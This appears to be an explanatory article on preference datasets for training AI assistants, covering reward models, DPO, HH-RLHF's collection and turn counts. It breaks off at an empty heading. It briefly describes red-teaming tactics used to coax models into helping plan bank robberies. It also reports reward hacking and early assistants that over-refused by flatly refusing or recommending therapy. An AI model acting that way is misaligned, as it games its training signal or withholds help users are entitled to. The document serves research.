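# Human preference datasets for training assistants: what they contain, their tilt towards single-turn prompts, and the case for multi-turn data

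## What a preference dataset is and how it trains an assistant

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, candidate replies to those prompts, and labels that record which reply somebody preferred. Developers of language assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these datasets to shape how much an assistant explains, when it refuses, and what tone it takes. A judgement that one reply is better than another is called a *comparison*, and whoever makes it is an *annotator*. Many annotators are crowdworkers, whom developers hire through online labour platforms. Others are users of a chat service. In some datasets, a second language model judges the replies, which researchers call AI feedback.

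Developers need such data because they first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and the resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this early stage. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar. Training on examples of good answers mostly fixes this. Preference tuning, in which the model learns from comparisons, usually follows. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, preference tuning is largely the stage that settles style and other qualities that are hard to write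 down as a rule.

Comparisons suit that job because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### One record and the three choices behind it

A single record is small:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A question asking who the South African president is |
| Reply A (from the model Flan-T5-XXL) | "Jacob Zuma" |
| Reply B (from the model GPT-4) | Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, with advice to check a recent source |
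| Label | B preferred |

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take this record from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on replies from many models. Their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shares its main title with Lambert's book. Reply B names a different politician, but it is also longer, more polite and more cautious, and the label applies to the reply as a whole. A reader can't tell from the record which of these differences decided the choice, and a model trained on thousands of such records can learn any feature that is more common in chosen replies than in rejected ones. Lambert points out that the chosen reply is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some developers ask for a rating on a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but most then reduce it to a plain A or B before training.

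Somebody had to decide which prompts to include, which replies to put side by side, and whose judgement to record. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write these decisions as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(replies given prompt) × Pr(label given prompt and replies)

The composition of a dataset can change any of the three. Its effect on the first is the most obvious, since an assistant learns little about tax questions from a dataset full of recipe requests.

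The second is easier to overlook. If the two replies in every pair are equally formal, even a large number of labels can't show whether annotators like formality. Movva and colleagues call a feature on which the replies do differ a *measurable preference*, and they compared these features in PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment. Annotators for both were asked to start conversations that touched on their values. PRISM's replies came independently from 21 different models, while Community Alignment's came from a single model asked for four replies expressing diverse values. The competing replies in PRISM mostly differ in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all, while those in Community Alignment differ in what they recommend.

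The third factor depends on the annotators and what the developer told them to reward. Users of LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, tend to vote against refusals, whereas the annotators of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset tended to favour replies that deflected unethical requests. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and replies, so differences between the annotators may not fully explain this contrast.

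The formula separates the number of turns in a dataset from who judged the replies. A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply. The number of turns belongs to the first factor, because the "prompt" in a conversation is everything before the reply being judged, including earlier messages and replies. The choice of judge belongs to the third factor. A dataset can therefore contain many long conversations labelled by a language model, or only one-message exchanges that people judged with care. The separation is less tidy within a single conversation, because the reply that wins at one turn usually becomes part of the prompt at the next. Movva and colleagues state their formula for independent records and note that it extends to conversations, where the records are not independent.

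### From labels to scores

A label carries very little information, just A or B, and training needs a quantity that can go up or down. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every reply a score and makes the chance that A beats B depend on the gap between the scores:

Pr(A beats B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 1 / 1.45 ≈ 0.69. The model predicts that A will win about 69 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

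Only the gap between two scores affects the predicted preference. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 0.69, so a score has no meaning by itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt can therefore determine those replies' scores relative to each other, but not relative to replies to other prompts. The same limit applies to replies that follow different conversation histories, since each history counts as a different prompt.

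A *reward model* is a model that produces such scores (some papers call it a preference model). To build one, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and reply. They then train the model on the dataset to reduce the penalty −log σ(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply). With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.37 if the annotator chose A and about 1.17 if the annotator chose B, so the unexpected choice produces the larger correction. Developers commonly make only one pass through the data, because a reward model trained repeatedly on the same comparisons starts to memorise them.

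The method assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. Liu and colleagues object that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring this can bias the scores. The 0.69 above could equally come from a crowd in which everybody leans mildly towards A or one in which 69 people always want A and 31 always want B. An assistant that always gives reply A would serve those two crowds very differently.

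### From scores to an assistant

In the older of the two main methods, the reward model guides *reinforcement learning*. The assistant writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. This cycle repeats over many thousands of prompts, which often come from the preference dataset. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's replies drift from those of the model it started as. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the drift, where β is a number the developer picks. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the annotators and is least reliable on replies unlike those in its training data. This kind of training tends to produce replies that exploit the reward model's errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with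 Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports replies that frequently opened with "Okay", among other repeated patterns, and concludes that the reward model remained easy to exploit even when training ran over several turns.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. They started from the same goal, average score minus β times drift, which has an exact ideal solution. The ideal assistant's probability for each reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this formula gives the score of a reply as β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference. The assistant's own probabilities can therefore replace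 the scores, and developers can train it directly on the comparisons. Each step raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the assistant currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. With β at 0.1, an assistant that has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one still implies only a 0.53 probability that the chosen reply is preferred, so training would continue to raise the chosen reply's relative probability.

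DPO is cheaper and simpler, and developers have used it or its variants for many well-known open models, including Llama 3 Instruct. But standard DPO learns from a fixed set of replies, often written by other models, and never scores new replies that the assistant produces during training. Lambert also notes that it can lower the probability of both replies, with the rejected one falling further, and that nobody understands well how this affects other behaviour. Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model may have the advantage where data are scarce or the assumptions behind the scores are doubtful. Both methods can use the same preference records, with the same gaps.

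### Single replies, last replies and whole conversations

Suppose a tenant's heating has failed and her landlord does not answer the phone. She opens a conversation with an assistant by asking what she can do.

In *single-turn* data, the annotator sees that message and two replies to it. One reply might list steps to take, and the other might ask where she lives and what her lease says. The record contains no earlier or later messages.

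Now suppose the conversation continues. By her fourth message, the tenant has said that she rents in Glasgow, has phoned twice and has a baby at home, and she asks for a letter to the landlord. The annotator reads the conversation and then two draft letters, one that mentions the baby and the phone calls and one that would suit any tenant. In a *final-turn comparison* like this one, the two candidates share the same history and differ only in the last reply. The data are *multi-turn* because at least one exchange precedes the reply the annotator judges.

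In a *conversation-level comparison*, the annotator says which of two whole conversations went better. Both start with the tenant's opening question. In one, the assistant first asks where she lives and later drafts a letter she can send. In the other, it explains English law immediately, she has to point out that Scotland has its own laws, and the letter comes late. Her messages also differ because she is reacting to different replies.

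The third kind can capture the benefit of asking the user a question, which the first two may miss. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that a direct answer usually looks better than a question, but a question may be better when the assistant knows too little. They add that an annotator can hardly tell which case it is without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does next. This seems right for the tenant's first message. However, each comparison of this kind requires two full conversations and yields one label, which does not identify which of the assistant's replies made the preferred conversation better.

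Terms vary across the literature. *InterMT* (2025), which covers conversations that mix text and images, uses "prefix preference" for final-turn comparisons and "chain-based preference" for judgements of a whole dialogue. The term "multi-turn dataset" is more troublesome because it doesn't specify which kind of comparison the dataset contains. According to *MUSIC* (2025), which proposes a way to build richer pairs, existing multi-turn preference datasets often contain pairs that differ only in the final turn. "Single-turn" is also ambiguous. Researchers often use "single-turn reinforcement learning" to mean that the assistant writes one reply per example, even if that reply follows a long history.

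### How one conversation becomes several examples

Annotators sometimes judge a conversation at every turn as it happens. At each step the assistant offers two replies, the annotator picks one, and the conversation continues from the pick. If the tenant's conversation runs to four turns, it contains four comparisons, and developers commonly split it into four training examples:

1. Her first message, with two replies and a label.
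2. The first turn with its winning reply, then her second message, with two replies and a label.
3. The first two turns with their winning replies, then her third message, with two replies and a label.
4. The first three turns with their winning replies, then her request for the letter, with two drafts and a label.

Each example has the same form as the record about South Africa's president but with a longer prompt, so the same training code handles all four. Lambert calls this unrolling and warns that it must be done carefully to avoid biasing the data.

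One source of bias is that longer conversations produce more training examples. If 80 conversations have one turn and 20 have four, splitting them at every turn gives 80 + 80 = 160 examples, so the long conversations are a fifth of the conversations but half of the examples. With ten turns each, they would provide 200 of 280 examples, or 71 per cent. Training then gives more weight to whatever distinguishes long conversations, such as their topics, the people who like to chat at length, or those people's tastes when they act as annotators. Examples from the same conversation also overlap heavily. The tenant's opening message appears in all four of hers, so those four contain less independent information than four examples from different people.

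OpenAI had a similar problem when training InstructGPT, an early assistant. Annotators ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Lambert recounts that scattering those pairs through the dataset as if they were unrelated made the reward model overfit, so the developers kept all pairs from one prompt together and averaged them, giving each prompt one grouped update. The same remedy would work for conversations. If each example is weighted by one over the number of judged turns in its conversation, the tenant counts once. Giving every example equal weight is reasonable if every reply an assistant writes matters equally, because long conversations then deserve their larger share, but not if every user or every problem matters equally.

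Splitting conversations into examples also changes the percentage of the data that counts as multi-turn. In the collection of 80 single-turn and 20 four-turn conversations, 20 per cent of the conversations are multi-turn. After splitting, 60 of the 160 examples, or 37.5 per cent, are multi-turn. The other 100 have no earlier exchange, because they are the 80 single-turn conversations and the first turns of the 20 longer ones.

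## How crowdworkers produced the Helpful and Harmless dataset

Anthropic built its Helpful and Harmless dataset, also called HH-RLHF, from conversations that crowdworkers judged at every turn. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that developers had used it to train more than 200 models, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still calls it a standard benchmark for alignment research.

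The dataset has two parts. For the helpful part, workers asked a model for help. For the harmless part, they did *red-teaming*, deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, by trying to make the model say something offensive or assist with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery.

### One conversation, step by step

Workers on both parts used nearly the same chat window, and each conversation went like this:

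1. The worker wrote a message. On the helpful task it could be any request that a model can handle in text, such as a question, an edit or a plan to talk through.
2. The window showed two replies, which could come from one model or from two different ones.
3. The worker clicked a button on a scale that ran from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. Helpfulness workers favoured the more helpful and honest reply. Red-teamers favoured the more harmful one.
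4. The conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked, and the worker wrote the next message.

A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, the first single-turn and the others final-turn. Anthropic dropped a comparison if the worker had chosen the weakest preference available. It gave the rest equal weight, however strong the preference.

Red-teaming conversations seem to have produced fewer comparisons each. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the attacks in Anthropic's companion paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They asked for four turns per conversation but did not enforce this, and most conversations had one to four. They count 17,739 attacks on the model that supplied nearly all the red-teaming comparisons. That model supplied about 42,000 comparisons, or roughly 2.4 per attack if both counts refer to the same conversations.

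### The workers

Anthropic recruited first on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a platform that pays by the task, where it invited US-based workers who held the "Masters" qualification. It also tried MTurk's general and international workers. Spot checks suggested their data was considerably worse, though the researchers did not study this systematically.

About 20 people soon accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations instead of vetting everybody, and listed those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied as "select" workers. They banned a few whose data was very poor. They also hired people on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour and found it easier to encourage careful work. MTurk workers were much faster and still supplied about 80 per cent of the dataset.

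The select group grew to around 30 people, roughly half from each platform. They received the high-priority tasks and talked with the researchers every day on Slack. A larger pool of MTurk workers mostly did red-teaming. Ganguli and colleagues count 324 red-teamers, about 50 of whom made about 80 per cent of the attacks. The researchers paid MTurk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets of five in an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time.

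The crowdworkers were not representative of the United States, let alone of everyone who uses an assistant. Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 23 were between 25 and 44 years old and 20 had at least a college degree. Among 115 workers from the larger pool, nobody was under 25 and 94 were white. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists the dataset among those with unrepresentative annotators.

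### Vetting and agreement

Bai and colleagues chose workers by their writing because they guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are also better judges of replies. They could check writing at a glance, which made it easier to assess than judgement. Researchers usually test workers' judgement by carefully labelling a small set of examples and comparing the workers' labels with their own. This works poorly for open-ended conversation, where every worker is talking about something different.

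The researchers tried having workers review one another's conversations. Workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the choice between two replies was harder, and the models kept changing in the meantime. The researchers also found poor agreement between how well workers did as reviewers and how good their own conversations looked in spot checks. This casts some doubt on the guess that good writers make good judges, although a noisy measure of judgement would give the same result.

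Bai and colleagues later compared their own labels with the workers' on about 320 pairs and found that the two groups agreed about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They call this poor and note that similar projects had reported higher figures. With 320 pairs, chance could move the figure by about five points either way. They also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Near-ties are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the dataset excluded pairs on which the worker had clicked the weakest preference.

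A model can still learn from noisy labels. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, perhaps because training on thousands of choices averages out individual mistakes. Averaging cannot remove mistakes that most workers share. On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier, the model scored the intended answer higher 86 per cent of the time.

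### What the workers decided and what they missed

Bai and colleagues say they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, but the instructions for helpfulness were more directive than this suggests. They linked to a page of worked examples. In one, someone asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. The page describes a reply of $317 as terrible, since the model had no access to the price, and recommends acknowledging this and giving a rough estimate. It also includes instructions to check specific facts and to view any web link "with great suspicion".

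Midway through the project, the researchers also sent the select workers a list of things to try, such as asking for a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper article, asking the model whether it had a family, and asking why machine screws matter when cooking pasta. The researchers therefore influenced the prompts, and the mix of prompts probably changed as the project went on.

The red-teaming instructions left more to the workers' judgment. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to make the model behave badly, avoid obvious profanity and keep each conversation to one topic, but did not define harm, which they regard as complex and subjective. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the workers' ideas of harm ranged from a question about alphabet soup to violent crime, and that the dataset gives them all equal weight. Because workers were paid per task, some reused a template to finish more tasks,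 asking for an insulting term for one group after another.

Some evidence on how far people agreed about harm comes from Ganguli and colleagues, who had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks for success and compared these ratings with the attackers' own. Agreement on the five-point scale was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure. These ratings cover whole conversations, so they are only an indirect guide to how reliably workers chose between two replies. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that workers had the expertise to judge some attacks. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making a drug would work.

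On the helpful task, the clearest failure was that workers often preferred replies containing made-up links. The models had no internet access and often invented web addresses. Bai and colleagues call these links one of the simplest possible lies to debunk. They say they did not expect much fact-checking, although their instructions asked for it. A link makes a reply look better researched, and a worker paid by the task loses money by stopping to test it.

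The reward model made similar errors. In the three test comparisons where it was most confidently wrong, it scored a polished but misleading reply above a better one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, people had written both replies, so the text was unlike anything in the training data. Careless labelling may therefore not be the only cause.

Bai and colleagues defend their light supervision on grounds of cost, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets this as treating annotators as a source of evidence about what is helpful, in contrast to approaches where annotators extend the designers' own judgement. If the labels are evidence, the design is weak because a crowd is usually wise when many people judge the same thing and their errors cancel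 out, but here the person who wrote the message was normally the only judge of the replies, and a few dozen people produced most of the data.

The Anthropic researchers also had crowdworkers apply their own values because, they argue, researchers should not be the only people to decide how assistants ought to behave. They suggest that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could build a preference dataset for that purpose, and they acknowledge that they avoided the question in their own dataset.

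### Three tranches

Almost all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the rest came from smaller models. Anthropic collected the data in three batches as its models improved.

The *base* tranche used the only model available at the start, which Anthropic had trained to behave as though every chat began with example conversations featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For the next tranche, the researchers used *rejection sampling*. The model usually wrote 16 replies to each message, a reward model trained on the base tranche scored them, and workers saw only high-scoring ones. The *online* tranche came from assistants trained with reinforcement learning. Over about five weeks, Anthropic retrained them roughly weekly on the newest comparisons and had workers chat with the updated versions. It ran several versions at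 once, partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies less varied.

During the online phase, Upwork workers could also edit a reply. When they did, Anthropic recorded the edited version as better than the original, instead of recording the worker's choice between the two models' replies. This affected less than 10 per cent of the online data.

Better models made workers' choices harder to predict. The final reward model picked the worker's preferred reply in 74 per cent of test pairs from the base tranche, 70 per cent from rejection sampling and 67 per cent from the online tranche. Bai and colleagues also trained two assistants on about 44,000 helpful comparisons each, one using only the base tranche and the other drawing equally from all three. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. Since the two datasets were the same size, the advantage probably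 came from better candidate replies, although the workers may also have improved during the project.

### Why the paper and the released file have different totals

The paper gives rounded counts for each tranche. *CLHA* (2024), which proposes a training method and tests it on this dataset, lists the exact sizes of the released subsets:

| Subset | Bai and colleagues | Released for training | Released for testing |
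|---|---|---|---|
| Base, helpful | 44,000 | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Base, red-teaming | 42,000 | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Rejection sampling, helpful | 52,000 | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Rejection sampling, red-teaming | 2,000 | not listed | not listed |
| Online, helpful | 22,000 | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Total | 162,000 | 160,800 | 8,552 |

The release therefore holds 169,352 comparisons, compared with 162,000 in the paper. Two differences seem to explain the gap. The paper's figures match the training files alone, and the test files add about 5 per cent, the share that Bai and colleagues describe setting aside. The release also has no subset for the 2,000 red-teaming comparisons from rejection sampling, which partly offsets this increase.

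About 73 per cent of the released training data is helpful data, and the online tranche has no red-teaming comparisons. The harmless part therefore consists of attacks on the earliest model, with no comparisons between the replies of Anthropic's better assistants to a hostile user. Anthropic also published a separate collection of 38,961 red-teaming transcripts, which includes nearly 7,900 attacks on models trained with reinforcement learning. Those transcripts have ratings of how well each attack succeeded, but no pairs of replies.

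People who use the dataset often trim it before training, which can remove the conversation history. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the records as multi-turn conversations but keeps only the last 300 characters of each version, or about three sentences. When the final reply is longer than that, the training text contains nothing the user said.

### Conversations that drift in opposite directions

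Each conversation continued from the reply the worker picked, which pushed helpfulness conversations towards better replies and red-teaming conversations towards more harmful ones. A helpfulness worker who asks for a cover letter, for example, picks the better of two drafts and then asks for changes to it. A red-teamer might thank the model for yesterday's tips on robbing a bank and ask for more, a trick Anthropic suggested to its workers. If one reply denies that the earlier conversation happened and the other plays along, he picks the one that plays along and presses for details. These choices accumulate, so by the fourth turn the model may already have given three replies that go along with the robbery.

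Red-teamers clicked the more harmful reply, but the reward model had to be trained to prefer the less harmful one, so Anthropic reversed the labels. Ganguli and colleagues trained their reward model to predict which reply the red-teamers had found less harmful. Each record in the released file has a version marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected", and in the harmless part "chosen" likewise means the less harmful reply, the one the worker did not click. Because each conversation continues from the reply the worker clicked, the history is built from "chosen" replies in the helpful part and "rejected" replies in the harmless part.

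The wording has misled people. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) states that workers chose the more harmless of each pair. Chehbouni and colleagues describe the task correctly, but they later write that annotators preferred a failing reply to a toxic one, when the annotators had clicked on the toxic one. They also read about 4,200 conversations from the harmless part of the dataset and found that the "chosen" reply was harmful in 44 per cent of them, and was labelled "chosen" only because the alternative was worse.

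Ganguli and colleagues give two reasons for asking workers to choose the more harmful of two replies. A model's replies vary between attempts, so showing two gives the worker twice as many chances to find a harmful one. The workers' choices also produce labelled pairs for training. Bai and colleagues add that this design let workers fully trick the models, which suited Anthropic's other research on harmful behaviour.

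The researchers acknowledge that, beyond the opening turn, the data rarely shows a good answer to a harmful request, because workers usually continued the conversation from the other reply. They had hoped for assistants that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they call "hostage negotiation". The data mostly taught their models what to avoid, which a model can easily do by flatly refusing. Earlier in the project, many of their assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The helpful data probably has a milder gap. Workers continued from the better reply each time, so its conversation histories should contain fewer bad answers for an assistant to recover from.

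Bai and colleagues advise others to have workers continue from the better reply, and planned to do so themselves. However, when they asked red-teamers in early versions of the experiment to pick the least harmful reply, some were confused about having to provoke bad behaviour and reward good behaviour at the same time, which often led to errors in the data. An interface could avoid this conflict by letting red-teamers mark the worse reply and then continuing from the other one, though they would find it harder to draw a model into serious misbehaviour.

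## What the other large datasets contain and how many turns they have

Anthropic's crowdworkers judged a model's replies while chatting with it, so HH-RLHF contains follow-up messages. Most other open preference datasets were built from existing text, such as Reddit posts or lists of instructions, with no user present to reply.

Many of the figures in the table below come from three papers. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) gives turn counts for several open datasets and for Meta's own data. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) gives them for HH-RLHF and for the votes on its own website. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024) lists who wrote and who judged the replies in ten datasets, but not the number of turns. Where the last column has no number, it describes the form of the records. The text is mostly English unless the table mentions other languages.

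| Dataset | Source of prompts | Source of replies | Judge | Size | Average turns or form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | The same crowdworkers | 169,352 comparisons | 2.3 or 3.0, depending on the count |
| OpenAI summarization | Reddit posts, some news articles | Models and people | Hired annotators | 176,625 comparisons | 1.0 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | Questions, many from Reddit | A model that searches the web | Hired annotators | 13,333 comparisons in Meta's copy | 1.0 |
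| StackExchange | Website users | Website users | Users' votes | 1,038,480 comparisons | 1.0 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | Reddit users | Reddit users | Users' votes | 385,000 comparisons | 1.0 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers | 161,443 messages, 35 languages | Branching conversations |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | Website visitors | 50 models | The same visitors | 243,329 conversations, 149 languages | 1.3 |
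| Arena Human Preference 140K | Website visitors | Many models | The same visitors | 135,634 votes, many languages | Votes within longer sessions |
| UltraFeedback | Older collections | Four models per prompt | GPT-4 | 340,025 pairs from 63,591 prompts | One prompt, four replies |
| BeaverTails | Questions meant to provoke harm | A language model | Hired annotators | About 360,000 comparisons | One question, two replies |
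| PKU-SafeRLHF | Questions, many about harm | Open chatbots | Hired annotators | Over 30,000 comparisons | One question, two replies |
| HelpSteer | Templates and human writers | Nvidia's own model | Hired annotators | 37,131 pairs from 8,592 prompts | Up to four replies per prompt |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Largely logs of real chats | Language models | Three to five annotators per pair | Over 40,000 pairs, several languages | Some with history, label on last reply |
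| Skywork-Reward | Older preference datasets | Mostly language models | Mixed | About 80,000 pairs | Inherited from its sources |
| Tülu 3 | Largely older collections | Many models | Mostly GPT-4o | About 270,000 pairs | Mainly single-turn |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Largely older collections | Language models | GPT-4.1 or nobody | 259,922 prompts, some multilingual | 10,000 prompts in a multi-turn category |
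| PRISM | Recruited participants | 21 models | The same participants | 8,011 conversations | Multi-turn |
| Community Alignment (2026 paper) | Annotators in five countries | One model, four replies | The same annotators | Almost 200,000 comparisons, several languages | Multi-turn |
| Meta's data for Llama 2 (internal) | Hired annotators | Meta's models | The same annotators | 1,418,091 comparisons | 3.9 |

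A dataset's size depends on the version. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* lists 385,000 comparisons for SHP, but Meta's copy had 74,882. Dong and colleagues kept 93,301, after removing pairs in which the winner's score wasn't more than twice the loser's and taking at most five pairs per post.

### Who judged the replies

SHP's labels come from Reddit votes. Its makers paired two comments on the same post and treated the later one as preferred if it had the higher score. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so a later comment that scores higher is probably one that voters preferred. However, the voters were not told to reward helpfulness and may have upvoted some comments for being funny.

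For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four models' replies to each prompt on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate human labels for helpfulness and safety, as does BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same group at Peking University. A developer can therefore see when annotators found the more helpful reply less safe.

The Allen Institute for AI labelled part of the preference data for its open model, Olmo 3, without comparing the replies. It labelled replies from a large model, Qwen3 32B, as better than replies from a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B, on the assumption that the large model usually does better (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

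They also added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. Their first attempt hurt performance, which they suspect was because most of the replies came from strong models and hardly differed. The results were much better once they included replies from weaker models in every set and used the worst reply as the rejected one. Some of the contrast in the data was therefore created deliberately, and may not reflect the differences people would notice between two good replies.

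### The multi-turn exceptions

Several open datasets do contain conversations, although they differ in what the judge compares.

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote both the users' messages and the assistant's replies. Each conversation is a tree that starts with one prompt and branches wherever people wrote alternative replies. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports over 10,000 fully annotated trees and 461,292 quality ratings. A tree has no single length, since its branches can differ in length, and Chiang and colleagues leave OpenAssistant's average number of turns blank.

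On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors who can't choose after the first replies can keep chatting with both models before voting. Each model then has its own earlier replies in its history, so a vote after the second turn compares whole conversations, unlike the final-turn comparisons in HH-RLHF. Conversations average 1.3 turns, so at most about a third of them can have gone past the first turn.

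The website later let users continue a conversation after voting, and a new pair of models received the earlier turns. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) describes a release of votes from April to July 2025, when the site worked this way. Each record is one vote, and a session may contain several, so counting records can overcount conversations.

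Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, like HelpSteer2-Preference, includes conversation histories but has labels only for the last reply. Many of its prompts come from WildChat, a public log of people's conversations with a free chatbot. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) explains that the developers wanted to avoid text written by ChatGPT, so they replaced the assistant's earlier replies with new ones, and annotators saw only the replacements. The users' messages are real, but the users were responding to the original replies, so a request to "shorten the second paragraph" may now follow a reply with only one paragraph.

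Capybara, a smaller dataset, has multi-turn dialogues with replies from open models and labels from GPT-4. Olmo 3's preference data also has a multi-turn category of 10,000 conversations, which make up 3.8 per cent of the prompts. Half come from "self-talk", in which a language model also plays the user, and developers made the other half by adding invented earlier turns to existing prompts. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 as primarily single-turn.

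### Two ways to count turns

Chiang and colleagues report an average of 2.3 turns for HH-RLHF, while Touvron and colleagues report 3.0. Part of the difference may come from what they counted. Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations, exactly twice the number of comparisons in the release, so they seem to have counted the chosen and rejected versions of each record separately. They also average over samples, while Touvron and colleagues average over dialogues. A per-sample average could be lower because splitting a four-turn conversation at every turn produces records of one, two, three and four turns, which average only 2.5.

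The same problem affects the overall average in *Llama 2*, which reports 1.6 turns across about 2.9 million comparisons, including Meta's own. Weighting each dataset's average by its number of comparisons gives about 2.5 turns, while counting each dialogue once gives about 1.7, close to the reported figure. The 1.6 average therefore makes the training data look more single-turn than it was.

The share of comparisons that include an earlier exchange is a more useful number. If annotators judge every turn, each dialogue yields one single-turn comparison, so the single-turn share is one divided by the average number of turns per dialogue. HH-RLHF averages 3.0 turns, so a third of its comparisons would be single-turn and the rest, about 111,000, would be multi-turn. Every other open dataset that Touvron and colleagues list averages 1.0 turns, so multi-turn comparisons would make up about 7 per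 cent of the 1.5 million open comparisons they list.

StackExchange supplies more than two-thirds of the open total and lowers that percentage considerably. Without StackExchange, the multi-turn share rises to about 24 per cent.

### What Meta collected for itself

Meta's annotators for Llama 2 wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two variants of the model, and rated how much better their choice was on a four-point scale. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and used its latest models to write the replies, much as Anthropic had done in its online phase. With an average of 3.9 turns per dialogue, about three-quarters of the comparisons, or roughly a million, would be multi-turn, nearly ten times as many as in HH-RLHF.

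For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators to hold multi-turn dialogues and compare replies at each turn. Meta then split each dialogue into separate examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the average number of turns per dialogue for each category. The last column below is one divided by that average, again assuming one comparison per turn. The bottom row combines the four categories.

| Category | Share of comparisons | Average turns per dialogue | Implied single-turn share |
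|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82% | 4.1 | 24% |
| Coding | 7% | 3.2 | 31% |
| Multilingual | 5% | 1.8 | 56% |
| Reasoning and tools | 6% | 1.6 | 63% |
| All | 100% | 3.8 | 29% |

Even Meta's data is therefore mostly single-turn outside general English and coding. The reasoning data may be mostly single-turn because a mathematics problem often needs no follow-up. It's harder to explain why conversations in other languages would be shorter.

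Meta used the open datasets to get its first reward models started, and later kept them in the training data because it saw no sign that they did harm.

### Logs of real use

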